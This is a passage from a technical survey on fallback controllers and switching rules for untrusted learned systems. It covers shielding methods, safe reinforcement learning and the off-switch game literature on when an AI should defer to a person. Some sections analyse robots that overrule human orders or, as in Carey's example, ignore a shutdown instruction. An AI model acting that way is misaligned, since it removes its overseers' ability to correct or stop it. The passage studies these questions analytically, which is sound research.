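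Suppose a car could collect a reward of 10 from its current position by steering around an obstacle. If the fallback brakes for one step instead, the car can still collect 9.2, so the override loses 0.8. If overrides like this make up 5% of the weighted visits, recovery regret is 0.04. A fallback that slowed down but began to steer around the obstacle might lose only 0.1, for a recovery regret of 0.005. A fallback that stops and waits for 40 steps loses more reward at each step.

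Recovery regret is closely related to the total reward that a system loses compared with the best controller. A standard identity in reinforcement learning equates this total with the average loss per visited state divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a recovery regret of 0.04 corresponds to 4 units of reward lost through the fallback's actions, and the untrusted controller's mistakes account for the rest of the loss. The correspondence is exact only if the reward function penalises accidents heavily enough that the best controller is also safe.

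High regret doesn't mean the override was a mistake. If the best action is worth 10, the fallback's action 8 and the network's proposal 7, the regret is 2 even though the override gained 1. Zero regret doesn't mean the fallback is good either, because the network may never have triggered it.

Banerjee and colleagues use the measure to argue for a fallback that plans ahead. Their planner searches for the most rewarding sequence of actions over the next *n* steps, but it may pass only through states from which the simpler fallback could still recover. If the planner finds no such sequence, the simple fallback acts. They prove that with an unlimited search at each depth, recovery regret shrinks at least as fast as γⁿ. Going from five steps to ten cuts this bound by 41% at γ = 0.9, but by only 5% at γ = 0.99. The proof assumes a deterministic world and a perfect model of it. In simulation, the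 planner also reduced the number of overrides. Because the simple fallback still determines which states are acceptable, the planner improves task performance during an override but does not enlarge the set of recoverable states.

### The off-switch game

In all these calculations, a separate rule decides who acts. If the fallback is a person, the untrusted system may be able to decide whether to consult that person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that has three options. It can take an action without consulting the person. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what the action is worth.

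If the person always decides correctly, the robot can never do better than to propose its action. The person allows good actions and stops bad ones, so the robot gets the action's value when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that proposing is strictly best whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

People make mistakes, though. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, proposing yields

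0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

Deferring therefore helps only if *e* is below 0.3. The robot would be wrong 30% of the time if it acted alone, so this is the learning-to-defer rule again. As the robot gets better, the person must get better too. The person's error rate must be below 5% if the robot is 95% sure, and below 1% if the robot is 99% sure.

These limits assume that gains and losses are equally large. Suppose instead that the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 otherwise, and that the person wrongly approves or rejects a proposal with probability e. Acting directly has an expected value of 8.99, while proposing the action first has an expected value of 9.99 − 10.99e. Proposing is therefore better if the person errs less than about 9% of the time, even though the robot is wrong only once in a thousand cases. A fairly unreliable person can thus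 be worth consulting when the rare failure is severe.

At the other extreme, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop prove in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) that, in a related game, asking someone who chooses at random is never better than acting alone. In the first example, an error rate of 0.5 makes proposing worth 2, half as much as acting.

A single error rate is a crude description of a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula in which mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when much is. The chance that the person allows an action worth U is

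π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where the *e* in the formula is the mathematical constant and a larger β means a more erratic person. At β = 5, the person wrongly allows an action worth −1 about 45% of the time, but an action worth −10 only 12% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

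C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ measures how sharply the person's approval rises with the action's value. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the switch were pressed at random equally often. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Δ is negative because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

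A designer could make a robot defer more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this reduces the value the robot produces, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Later versions of the game differ in how they represent human error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, recast it as a game of incomplete information. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that the irrational person in this version picks the worse option on purpose, which few people do. The error rate *e* above is simplified in the same way, since it mixes someone who is always right with someone who is always wrong. In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the person has trouble telling similar options apart,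 and the robot learns the person's tastes from a list of choices, for example between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. They again find that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

### Obeying a fallible person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who orders a particular action at each step, rather than only approving or stopping actions with an off switch. The robot decides whether to follow each order. It doesn't know the person's preferences but can infer them from past orders. Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as the average extra reward the robot earns compared with always obeying.

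A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so it can never do better than the person's own decisions. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that it should always obey only if the person never errs. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best one. The more often the person errs, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying. But the gain also takes longer to reach, because the orders of someone who errs often are poor evidence of what that person wants.

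These results depend on the robot's model being right. Suppose a person chooses routes by time, cost and scenery, but the robot's model includes only time and cost. The robot will treat a scenic detour as a mistake and overrule it. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots that lacked relevant features could do worse than robots that always obeyed, while robots with irrelevant extra features still did better. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey the first ten orders regardless and record how often they match the actions its model would have chosen. If they often don't match, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. This check protected the robots with missing features and didn't make the others perform worse.

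Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, takes the same objection further. In one example, a programming error gives the robot the wrong beliefs about what the person could want. In 5% of cases it ignores an instruction to shut down and causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The most it can gain in any other case is 2, so the person would be better off without the robot, however well they give instructions. The fallback's competence is irrelevant here because the robot has already ruled out what the person is trying to tell it.

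In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes ranking deference above the task in the system's goals, so that deference doesn't depend on comparing error rates. He proves that violations then grow in proportion to the errors in the learned goals and in the system's control. The off-switch game also assumes that the robot and the person want the same thing. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) drops this assumption and weighs the system's better information against the chance that its goals differ from the person's.

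### When the person lacks information

Even someone who never makes a mistake can be a poor fallback if the system knows something they don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely:

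| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The user makes no errors in either case. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make the best system defer less, although deferring is always optimal once the person knows everything the system knows.

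In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a person can override an AI system only when the system asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) also gives each side information the other lacks. In its example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf, which is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The robot's sensors detect a broken bracket, but the operator knows only that such proposals are hazardous 30% of the time. With u = 430, H = 840 and a stop worth 0, the operator should override only if the chance of a hazard exceeds 34%, and so would let the robot proceed. The robot therefore has no reason to accept the penalty for asking, and the shelf may collapse. If both understood a question to mean "this is dangerous", the operator would stop the robot, and the pair would gain an average of 96 per task compared with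 never asking. The operator applies the correct threshold in both cases and needs only the robot's information to decide better.

### Performance floors

It is often hard to estimate H, or the probability of a bad output, well enough to use a threshold. Another family of methods instead requires the combined system to do nearly as well as a trusted baseline, so the fallback's performance sets a floor for the combined system's.

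*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses between a baseline option and *K* untested ones. Its total expected reward must never fall below a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline alone would have earned. The learner tries a promising option only if its total would stay above this minimum even on a pessimistic estimate, and otherwise takes the baseline.

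Suppose α is 10% and an untested option might yield no reward. Ignoring chance variation, the learner must use the baseline nine times before it can try that option once. This number is the same whether the baseline yields 0.5 or 0.8 per round, because the savings and the floor are both proportional to the baseline's reward. But waiting loses more reward when the baseline is weaker. If the best option yields 0.9 per round, nine rounds of waiting lose 3.6 with a baseline of 0.5 and 0.9 with a baseline of 0.8.

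Wu and colleagues prove that over *n* rounds the learner's total loss compared with always taking the best option is at most of the order

√(nK) + K/(αμ₀)

where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the usual price of learning, and the second is the price of the floor. A higher μ₀ reduces the second term, since a 10% shortfall from a better baseline leaves more room for trials. With ten untested options and α = 10%, it is 200 for a baseline that pays 0.5 and 125 for one that pays 0.8.

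*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) studies a learner that cannot experiment and has only a record of past decisions. If an action appears in the record fewer than a chosen minimum number of times in a given state, the learner copies the baseline's probability of taking that action there, and it optimises freely only over the other actions. With high probability, the resulting policy is at least as good as the baseline minus an error term. That term is inversely proportional to the square root of the minimum count, so quadrupling the minimum halves the error.

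A better baseline raises this floor directly, but how often it chooses each action also matters, because the baseline usually produced the data the learner uses. Suppose the learner can change how often it takes an action in a given state only if the data contain at least 20 examples of that action there, and the state appears 500 times. The baseline chose action A, worth 4, in 97% of cases and action B, worth 10, in 3%. B appears only 15 times, so the learner must keep it at 3% and earns 4.18 on average. If the baseline had chosen B 10% of the time, B would have appeared 50 times, and the learner could have switched to it entirely and earned 10. The second baseline earns only 4.6 on its own, slightly more than the first, but its more varied choices allow a much larger improvement.

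*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines a floor with an override rule. The agent is an idealised learner that no computer could run exactly, and its fallbacks are one or more trusted "mentors", who may be people or other AI systems. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs also allow for a large loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, anything unfamiliar therefore looks like a poor gamble to the agent. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value drops to −1 or below. Because no mentor can actually earn less than 0, this threshold can be set without estimating how good the mentor is.

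Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The chance that a takeover begins is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that the agent, when acting on its own, will not be the first to do anything that could be identified as new by a sufficiently simple rule. A mentor therefore needs to know only one safe action in each situation, rather than recognise every dangerous one. But mentors with a narrow range of behaviour limit the agent, because it cannot readily try a simple, useful action that no mentor has taken.

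## Simulations that change the switching rule or the fallback

In a simulation, engineers can run the same vehicle over the same course several times, change only the switching rule or only the fallback, and compare the results. They can rarely make such a clean comparison with real vehicles, because no two trips are alike and nobody wants to install a worse fallback on purpose.

### Three switching rules for one fallback

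Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and its fallback brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. A level crossing six metres long lies ahead. No train is due, so the car may drive across, but it must never stop on the tracks. The network's proposed action is to hold the car's speed, and the monitor checks ten times a second, or once per metre. The terminal set contains every state in which the car is stopped off the crossing.

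Model predictive shielding tests a single plan at each check, in which the network drives for one more step and the fallback then takes over. If the plan keeps the car safe and ends in the terminal set, the network keeps control. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately. When the car is 10.5 metres from the crossing, one more step would bring it to 9.5 metres, and braking from there would leave it half a metre onto the tracks, so the fallback brakes immediately and the car stops half a metre short. Driving on would have been safe, but model predictive shielding does not test that plan.

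A rule called gatekeeper runs the same test for many handover times, starting with the latest. With a search horizon of two seconds, it first simulates the network driving for two seconds and the fallback braking after that. By then the car would be 3.5 metres past the far side of the crossing, so the plan is valid and the network keeps control. Handing over after 0.1 to 0.6 seconds would leave the car on the tracks, but gatekeeper needs only one later time that works. With a search horizon of half a second, it would find no valid handover time, and the fallback would brake as it does under model predictive shielding.

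Backup control barrier functions are filters that carry out the permitted command closest to the proposed one. At each moment, the filter calculates how far short of the crossing the car would stop if the fallback braked now, and it limits how fast this margin may shrink. The fallback never drives, but its braking strength determines the margin. Suppose the margin may shrink per second by no more than its current size. At 30 metres from the crossing, the margin is 20 metres and holding the speed uses up 10 metres of it per second, so the filter leaves the command alone. If the car were still doing 10 m/s at 15 metres, the margin would be 5 metres and the filter would brake at 2.5 m/s². The filter therefore starts to slow the car earlier than model predictive shielding does, but more gently.

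Kim and colleagues compare these rules by the states in which each one leaves the untrusted controller's command unchanged. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the command unchanged wherever model predictive shielding does, because one of the plans gatekeeper tests is to hand over to the fallback after one step. Gatekeeper also leaves the command unchanged wherever backup control barrier functions do, except possibly at the edges of that region.

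In the second three-state example from Miller and colleagues, the untrusted controller can return from the middle state but the fallback cannot, so model predictive shielding rejects every proposal there. If gatekeeper searches two steps ahead, it finds that the untrusted controller will be back at the start, where the fallback can hold the system. Utilisation rises from zero to 100% with the same fallback.

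In exchange, gatekeeper relies on a prediction of what the untrusted controller will do. Three tenths of a second after the approval, the car is 7.5 metres from the crossing, and the fallback could stop it only on the tracks. If the controller now slows the car unexpectedly, the fallback may have no safe option. Under model predictive shielding, the fallback can bring the car to a safe stop after every check, whatever the controller does next. Abate and colleagues solved a similar problem by requiring the untrusted controller to submit its commands in advance, so that the monitor could carry them out itself. Simulating the controller instead is reasonable if it is a fixed program that always gives the same command in the same state, but risky if someone may have tampered with it or if it responds to things the simulation leaves out.

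### The hallway and the highway

Kim and colleagues tried the three rules on a robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and starts again from the left each time it reaches the end. The robot can hide from the obstacle only in a pocket in the side wall. The untrusted controller heads straight for the goal. The fallback drives the robot to the pocket and waits there, or keeps it at the goal if it has already arrived.

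The untrusted controller kept control on 28.8% of steps with backup control barrier functions, 55.3% with model predictive shielding and 87.5% with gatekeeper. Only the robot with gatekeeper reached the goal. It hid in the pocket during the first sweep and left once it could get far enough before the next one. With the other two rules, the robot went back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. Model predictive shielding therefore lost all of the task's value even though the untrusted controller acted on more than half of the steps.

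Their second task was a drive along a five-lane highway. The untrusted controller stays in its lane at 10 m/s, and the fallback moves the car to a designated lane farther to the side. The untrusted controller's share was 60.8% with backup control barrier functions, 67.5% with model predictive shielding and 100% with gatekeeper, and the car reached the goal every time. In the run that Kim and colleagues describe, the car's own lane was clear, but another vehicle was moving in the lane between it and the fallback's lane. The first two rules triggered an unnecessary lane change, presumably because the other vehicle was about to block the fallback's path. Gatekeeper approved driving straight ahead for six seconds at a time, the longest period it searched.

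Each percentage is an average over five trials with random starting conditions, and Kim and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between trials. The highway trials all used the same arrangement of obstacles. The measure also penalizes backup control barrier functions heavily, because a slight steering correction counts as much as a full takeover. In the hallway, though, the filter also kept the robot from reaching its destination, so its corrections there were more than slight.

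The longer search need not slow the system down. In the hallway, gatekeeper took 10.9 milliseconds per decision when it tested its plans one after another and 1.3 when it tested them in parallel, the same as model predictive shielding. Predicting the obstacle's motion is more demanding. The plans ran for up to 10 seconds under the untrusted controller and another 12 under the fallback, so the monitor had to predict the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds ahead. The simulated obstacle moved at a constant speed, which a pedestrian would not do.

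### A learned switching rule

Miller and colleagues also kept the fallback unchanged, but they trained the switching rule by reinforcement learning. In each of their five scenarios, one or more vehicles follow a leader closely without hitting it. The first is cruise control on a straight road, the second uses vehicles that can turn, and the third adds an obstacle. The fourth has aircraft flying near the ground and buildings, and the fifth has four followers in formation. In the scenarios with turning vehicles and aircraft, the fallback resembles the untrusted controller but does not accelerate to catch up.

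The researchers trained one version of the rule with a reward for every step under the untrusted controller, and another with a reward for every step the follower spent in a zone behind the leader. They tested each version after every round of training and kept the best copy that had caused no accident. They compared these with a reachability rule, which calculates every state the untrusted controller might reach in a short time and switches to the fallback if any of them is unacceptable. The table gives the percentage of time under the untrusted controller, averaged over 100 runs with random starts.

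| Scenario | Reachability rule | Learned rule, rewarded for utilisation | Learned rule, rewarded for position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 19.5 | 65.3 | 5.6 |
| Turning vehicles | 7.4 | 56.6 | 13.3 |
| Turning vehicles with obstacle | 77.9 | 52.5 | 48.2 |
| Aircraft | 48.1 | 89.0 | 59.5 |
| Four followers | 53.8 | 46.8 | 47.2 |

None of the rules led to a safety violation in these runs. When trained for utilisation, the learned rule used the untrusted controller more than the reachability rule did in three scenarios and less in two. It was also faster, which would allow more frequent checks. In the aircraft scenario, it took about 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 190 for the reachability rule.

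Miller and colleagues attribute the two worse results to training that found a safe rule but not the best one. They also suggest that there was little room for improvement in these scenarios, since the two rewards led to almost the same utilisation. But the reachability rule reached 77.9% with an obstacle and had no accidents, so either there was room for improvement or that rule was riskier. There is some evidence that it was riskier, because in a separate set of three runs the follower came within 32 to 76 milliseconds of a collision under the reachability rule, and no closer than 179 milliseconds under the learned one.

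The reachability rule differed between scenarios, which weakens the comparison. In cruise control, it tested whether the next states lay in the recoverable set, which Miller and colleagues could work out by hand for that scenario. In the other four scenarios, it tested only whether the next states were safe, and their own counterexample shows that this test can fail. Even in cruise control, the follower broke the safety limit in one run with an altered starting position. That position may have been outside the recoverable set, and the proof for the set covers only systems that start inside it.

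The last column of the table shows that utilisation may have little to do with performance. When Miller and colleagues rewarded position in the cruise-control scenario, the untrusted controller's share fell from 65.3% to 5.6%, but the average distance to the leader changed only from 12.3 to 11.6. The untrusted controller always accelerates or brakes as hard as it can, while the fallback adjusts its acceleration to the size of the error. The fallback seems to have performed at least as well. If so, maximising utilisation would not have improved performance.

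A learned rule also depends on the behavior of the particular untrusted controller it was trained with, so updating that controller could make the training out of date.

### A fallback that makes progress

Banerjee and colleagues kept the test from model predictive shielding but changed the fallback, letting the planner described earlier choose the replacement actions. In their experiments, the planner searched five steps ahead.

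They compared the two systems on 13 tasks. Five have a fixed environment, such as a road with a speed limit or a single obstacle. The other eight use four courses with moving obstacles, each run with two kinds of robot, one that can accelerate in any direction and one with two driven wheels. On three of the courses, the goal lies inside one or two circular walls that rotate around it, each with a single opening. A robot that meets the edge of an opening triggers an override. The simple fallback pushes the robot back out, so it has to try again, while the planner can take it through.

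The effect was largest on the course with two thick walls. For the robot that can accelerate in any direction, overrides fell from 239.8 per episode with the simple fallback to 24.2 with the planner, and the average return (the total reward per episode) rose from −0.9 to 13.0. With the simple fallback, overrides often became more frequent during training. The learned controller explored less and headed more directly for the goal, so the walls blocked it more often.

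Across the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the system averaged about 21 overrides per episode with the planner and 90 without it, according to the paper's table of results. (The paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1.) An episode lasted at most 500 steps, so overrides occurred on at least 4% of steps with the planner and at least 18% with the simple fallback. The average return was 11.9 with the planner and 7.3 without it.

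More than 60% of the planner's overrides came from one task, in which the two-wheeled robot had to pass several moving obstacles. The planner reduced overrides there only from 144.9 to 105.2. The return rose from 6.3 to 7.4, a small difference given standard deviations of 2.1 and 3.7 over five training runs. A better fallback can add little to the final result if it almost never acts. On the course with one wall, the robot that can accelerate in any direction needed only 0.2 overrides per episode without the planner and 0.1 with it, and the return was 11.6 in both cases.

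Even the simple fallback was far better than none. On the same eight tasks, Banerjee and colleagues trained three learners that had no shield and received penalties for accidents instead. All three ended with negative returns on every task because they learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

The planner's reduction in overrides must come from what happens after an override, because both systems use the same test to decide when to override. Given the same state and proposed action, they make the same decision. The planner gets the robot out of trouble sooner. The learner also learns to propose better actions, because it receives a large penalty whenever it triggers an override and the planner's replacement action goes into its training data as an example of what to do.

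The five tasks with a fixed environment give a rough indication of how much the fallback affects what the learner learns. By the end of training, neither system needed any overrides on these tasks, so neither the planner nor the simple fallback directly affected the final test. On the task with an obstacle between the start and the goal, the learner trained with the planner still earned 20.2 on average, while the one trained with the simple fallback earned −1.8, a difference that must have arisen during training. The difference varied a good deal between runs, and on a task about driving a weak car up a hill, the learner trained with the simple fallback did slightly better, at 85.1 to 81.2. On the courses with moving obstacles, the fallback affects the result both through training and by overriding the learner during the test. Freezing the two learners after training and swapping their fallbacks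 could separate these effects.

The planner also depends on the learner. Five steps are too few to reach the goal, so the planner uses the learner's estimate of the reward that will follow the fifth step. In one version of the theorem about recovery regret, the bound is 2εγⁿ, where ε is the largest error in those estimates, γ is the discount per step and *n* is the number of steps searched. A poorly trained learner can therefore make the trusted fallback worse at the task, but can't make it unsafe. This happened early in training, when the planner would get the robot through the first wall and then leave it stuck for a long time in front of the second.

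Search depth also mattered. On the course with two thick walls, a one-step search did not work. Five-step and nine-step searches eventually reached the same performance, but the nine-step search reached it sooner.

The planner took about 0.4 seconds to plan each override. A car that makes ten decisions a second would have to wait four steps for each one. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code and more processors to shorten the delay considerably. Until then, such a planner suits slow robots or simulated training better than emergency braking.

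### Enlarging the recoverable set

The planner doesn't change the recoverable set, so the monitor still stops the untrusted controller in the same places. Several methods from 2026 try to move the boundary of that set. They start from the problem that engineers can usually prove a fallback safe only in a small terminal set, where the monitor's prediction must end.

Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, test their method on an object that moves along a line towards a wall. The strongest available force changes its speed by 1 m/s every second, and the fallback always pushes away from the wall at full strength. At 1 m/s, the object can stop within half a metre. But the terminal set contains no states closer than two metres to the wall, and the monitor predicts only two seconds ahead. These definitions imply that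 an object moving towards the wall at 1 m/s must be at least two metres away for the prediction to end in the terminal set. The filter therefore requires four times the distance that the fallback needs. A prediction of 3.5 seconds would reduce this to half a metre. Because the fallback already uses the strongest available force, only a better proof or a longer prediction can reduce the required distance.

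Chun and colleagues enlarge the terminal set in advance. A computer searches for a larger region and a controller that brings every state in it back to the original terminal set in time, within the limits on force and position. To prove each requirement, the program expresses it as a polynomial that must never be negative and tries to write that polynomial as a sum of squares. The new region then serves as the terminal set, and the fallback uses the new controller until the state reaches the original set. With the same two-second prediction, the untrusted controller kept control of the object for longer. For a simplified quadcopter described by four numbers, the gain was slight. Chun and colleagues compare the regions by eye in plots and leave larger systems to future work.

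In *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026), the terminal set grows while the vehicle is moving. The program simulates the fallback past the usual horizon, until the simulated vehicle reaches the terminal set. It then covers the path with a chain of small regions, proves that the fallback carries every state in one region into the next, and stores the regions. After that, a short prediction is enough if it ends in any stored region, because the program has already proved that the fallback leads from there to the original terminal set.

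Their simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has to descend into a narrow slot from a height of 11 metres to 0, while its fallback climbs back out and hovers at 12 metres. When the filter predicted five seconds ahead and had no memory, it stopped the drone at 8.64 metres. With 7.5 seconds it stopped the drone at 5.04 metres, and with ten seconds the drone reached the goal. With the memory, a five-second prediction was enough to reach the goal. Three additions to the stored regions, one every five seconds, reduced the lowest height the filter allowed from 8.64 metres to 5.33, then to 2.36, and finally to 0.49 metres below the goal. After 15 seconds, the filter no longer changed the untrusted controller's commands.

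The fallback was the same in all of these runs. The ten-second run confirms that it could always have climbed out from the bottom of the slot, and only the monitor's ability to establish this had improved. A longer prediction would also have been fast enough here. Doubling its length raised the simulation time from 1.2 to 2.5 milliseconds per step, while the stored regions added at most half a millisecond, and the drone had 20 milliseconds between commands. Storing regions would matter more for a vehicle that is slower to simulate.

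van Wijk and colleagues did change what the fallback does. As described earlier, they use one controller to bring the system back to the terminal set and another to keep it there. For an object on a line, the return controller could react 30 times as strongly to the same error as the holding controller, up to the same limit on force. They then simulated a quadrotor landing in a narrow slot, much like the one in Uzun and Daş. The standard filter kept the drone far from the goal. With a separate return controller it came much closer but still did not arrive. It reached the goal only when the program kept adjusting the return controller's six settings during the flight, so that the fallback climbed more forcefully as the drone went deeper.

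Both quadrotors landed, one because the monitor could prove more about an unchanged fallback and the other because the fallback became faster. A landing alone does not show which change was responsible. The method with a separate return controller also depends on choosing that controller well. Van Wijk and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the recoverable set shrinks to the terminal set alone.

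The size of the set matters in ordinary operation, for example on a delivery robot. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) combine a learned controller with a standard steering method that aims at a point farther along the path. The robot drives on pavements about two metres wide, so it must stay within one metre of its path. It can drive at up to 1 m/s and turn at up to 0.5 radians per second, so its tightest circle at full speed has a radius of two metres. At full speed and half a metre from the path, it can turn back in time only if it is heading away at an angle of 41 degrees or less. At 0.9 metres, the limit is 18 degrees. A fallback that steers less sharply can recover from fewer states. Jäger and colleagues also require the set to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its states stays inside it, and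 this can exclude some states from which the fallback could recover.

The switching rule in these simulations is latched, meaning that the fallback keeps control for a minimum time after each override. The latch makes a small set more restrictive for the learned controller. Suppose the minimum is two seconds. If the learned controller drives for three seconds on average before it is about to leave the set, it has control 60% of the time. If a smaller set cuts those three seconds to half a second, the learned controller's share falls to 20%, although it drives exactly as before. With a small enough set, the fallback would control the robot almost all the time.

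Jäger and colleagues report that the combined system stayed safe in simulation and followed paths about as well as established methods. The fallback is one of those methods, so a robot that rarely used its learned controller could have achieved the same result. Determining whether the learned controller contributed anything would require knowing its utilisation and how well the fallback performs alone.

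### When a better rule and a better fallback do the same job

In the level-crossing example, stronger brakes would let the network drive closer to the tracks under model predictive shielding, but the car still could not cross, because it would have to pass through positions from which braking would leave it on the crossing. Engineers could get the car across by switching to gatekeeper and keeping the braking fallback, or by keeping model predictive shielding and using a fallback that can drive clear of the tracks before braking. With that new fallback, gatekeeper would have no further benefit at this crossing.

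The benefit of a switching rule therefore depends on the fallback used to evaluate it. Kim and colleagues tried three rules with one fallback per task. In their highway simulation, a fallback that braked in its own clear lane would probably have prevented most of the needless lane changes under model predictive shielding too, and gatekeeper's 32.5-point advantage would have been much smaller. They warn of the opposite case, in which a poor fallback hides the advantage of a better rule. If the fallback could recover from almost no states, most of the later handover times would fail the test as well.

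Banerjee and colleagues instead tested two fallbacks with one switching rule. In their courses with rotating walls, gatekeeper might have let the robot through some openings without a planner, if it could predict what the learned controller would do. An experiment with both rules and both fallbacks could measure how far a better rule can substitute for a better fallback, or the reverse, as long as the untrusted controller stayed the same in all four combinations. Otherwise, a controller that had adapted to one fallback would make that fallback look better than it is.

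## Experiments that train a learner behind a shield

A learned controller adapts to its fallback because it receives the reward for the fallback's actions. Behind a shield, the learner only proposes an action, and if the shield replaces it, the reward and the next state come from the replacement. A learner that keeps proposing to accelerate towards a wall will find that these proposals make the car brake, as if the shield's response were part of the environment.

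In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that a learner trained behind a perfect safety filter need not end up with less reward than an unshielded one. Many researchers had expected it to, and the paper describes two reasons. Strict limits on what a learner may try can interfere with learning, and a controller that takes no account of its filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action, so that the system switches back and forth.

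### The filtered decision process

Oh and colleagues model the task as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action, with later rewards counting for less. Some states are failures, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is safe only if it has zero probability of ever reaching one. The more common approach limits the expected penalty from failures, which still allows an occasional failure.

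An action is safe if every state it might lead to lies in the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one controller could stay safe forever. A perfect filter φ takes a state *s* and a proposal *a* and returns the action that the system carries out. In every state of the kernel, it must meet two conditions:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the proposal.
- If *a* is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

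The filtered decision process treats the filter as part of the environment, so proposing *a* has the consequences and the reward of carrying out φ(s, a):

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

The theorem has three parts. First, the system never leaves the kernel during training, whatever the learner proposes. Second, a learning method that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one, as long as it explores enough. Third, a policy whose value is within ε of the best in the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe policy's value in the real one, provided the same filter stays in place.

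Suppose a car in front of an obstacle can brake, steer around it or drive straight on. Braking is worth 4 and steering is worth 9, assuming the best possible driving afterwards. Driving straight on might cause a crash, so the filter replaces it with, say, braking. For the learner, proposing to brake, steer or drive straight on is therefore worth 4, 9 and 4 respectively. The best is 9, the same as the best safe driver would get.

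The proof generalises this example. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged and turns every other action into a safe one, so choosing the best proposal amounts to choosing the best safe action. The same equation therefore determines the value of each state in both processes. Since that equation has only one solution, the best attainable values are the same too.

If the fallback steered instead of braking, the proposals would be worth 4, 9 and 9, and the best would still be 9. With a perfect filter, the fallback's skill at the task therefore doesn't affect the best final reward, although it may affect how quickly the learner reaches it.

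The filtered process also does not penalize overrides. If the fallback steers well, a learner can keep proposing to drive straight into the obstacle without losing any reward. The filter can therefore still override the learner often after training with no loss of value, but removing the filter from such a learner would be dangerous.

Suppose the fallback cannot recover from the position that steering leads to. A filter that relies on this fallback must block steering as well, so all three proposals are worth 4. The learner can still find the best policy that the filter allows, but it will never earn more than 4, however long it trains. This is why the proof needs a filter that protects the whole kernel. Oh and colleagues summarise their result as applying to a "sufficiently permissive" filter, which is reasonable if the best safe policy stays inside the smaller set, though an engineer will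 rarely know in advance whether it does.

### Two tasks for a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. In the first, a small two-wheeled car must drive to a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the second, it must follow a circle as fast as it can inside a square wall.

Exact methods for computing the kernel do not scale beyond about six continuous variables, and the car's observations have 40 or 72. The team therefore trained a neural network as the fallback and a second network to estimate how safe each state is. They paired the fallback with two monitors. The value monitor overrides the learner if the safety estimate is too low. The rollout monitor simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action if the car comes almost to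 a stop without an accident.

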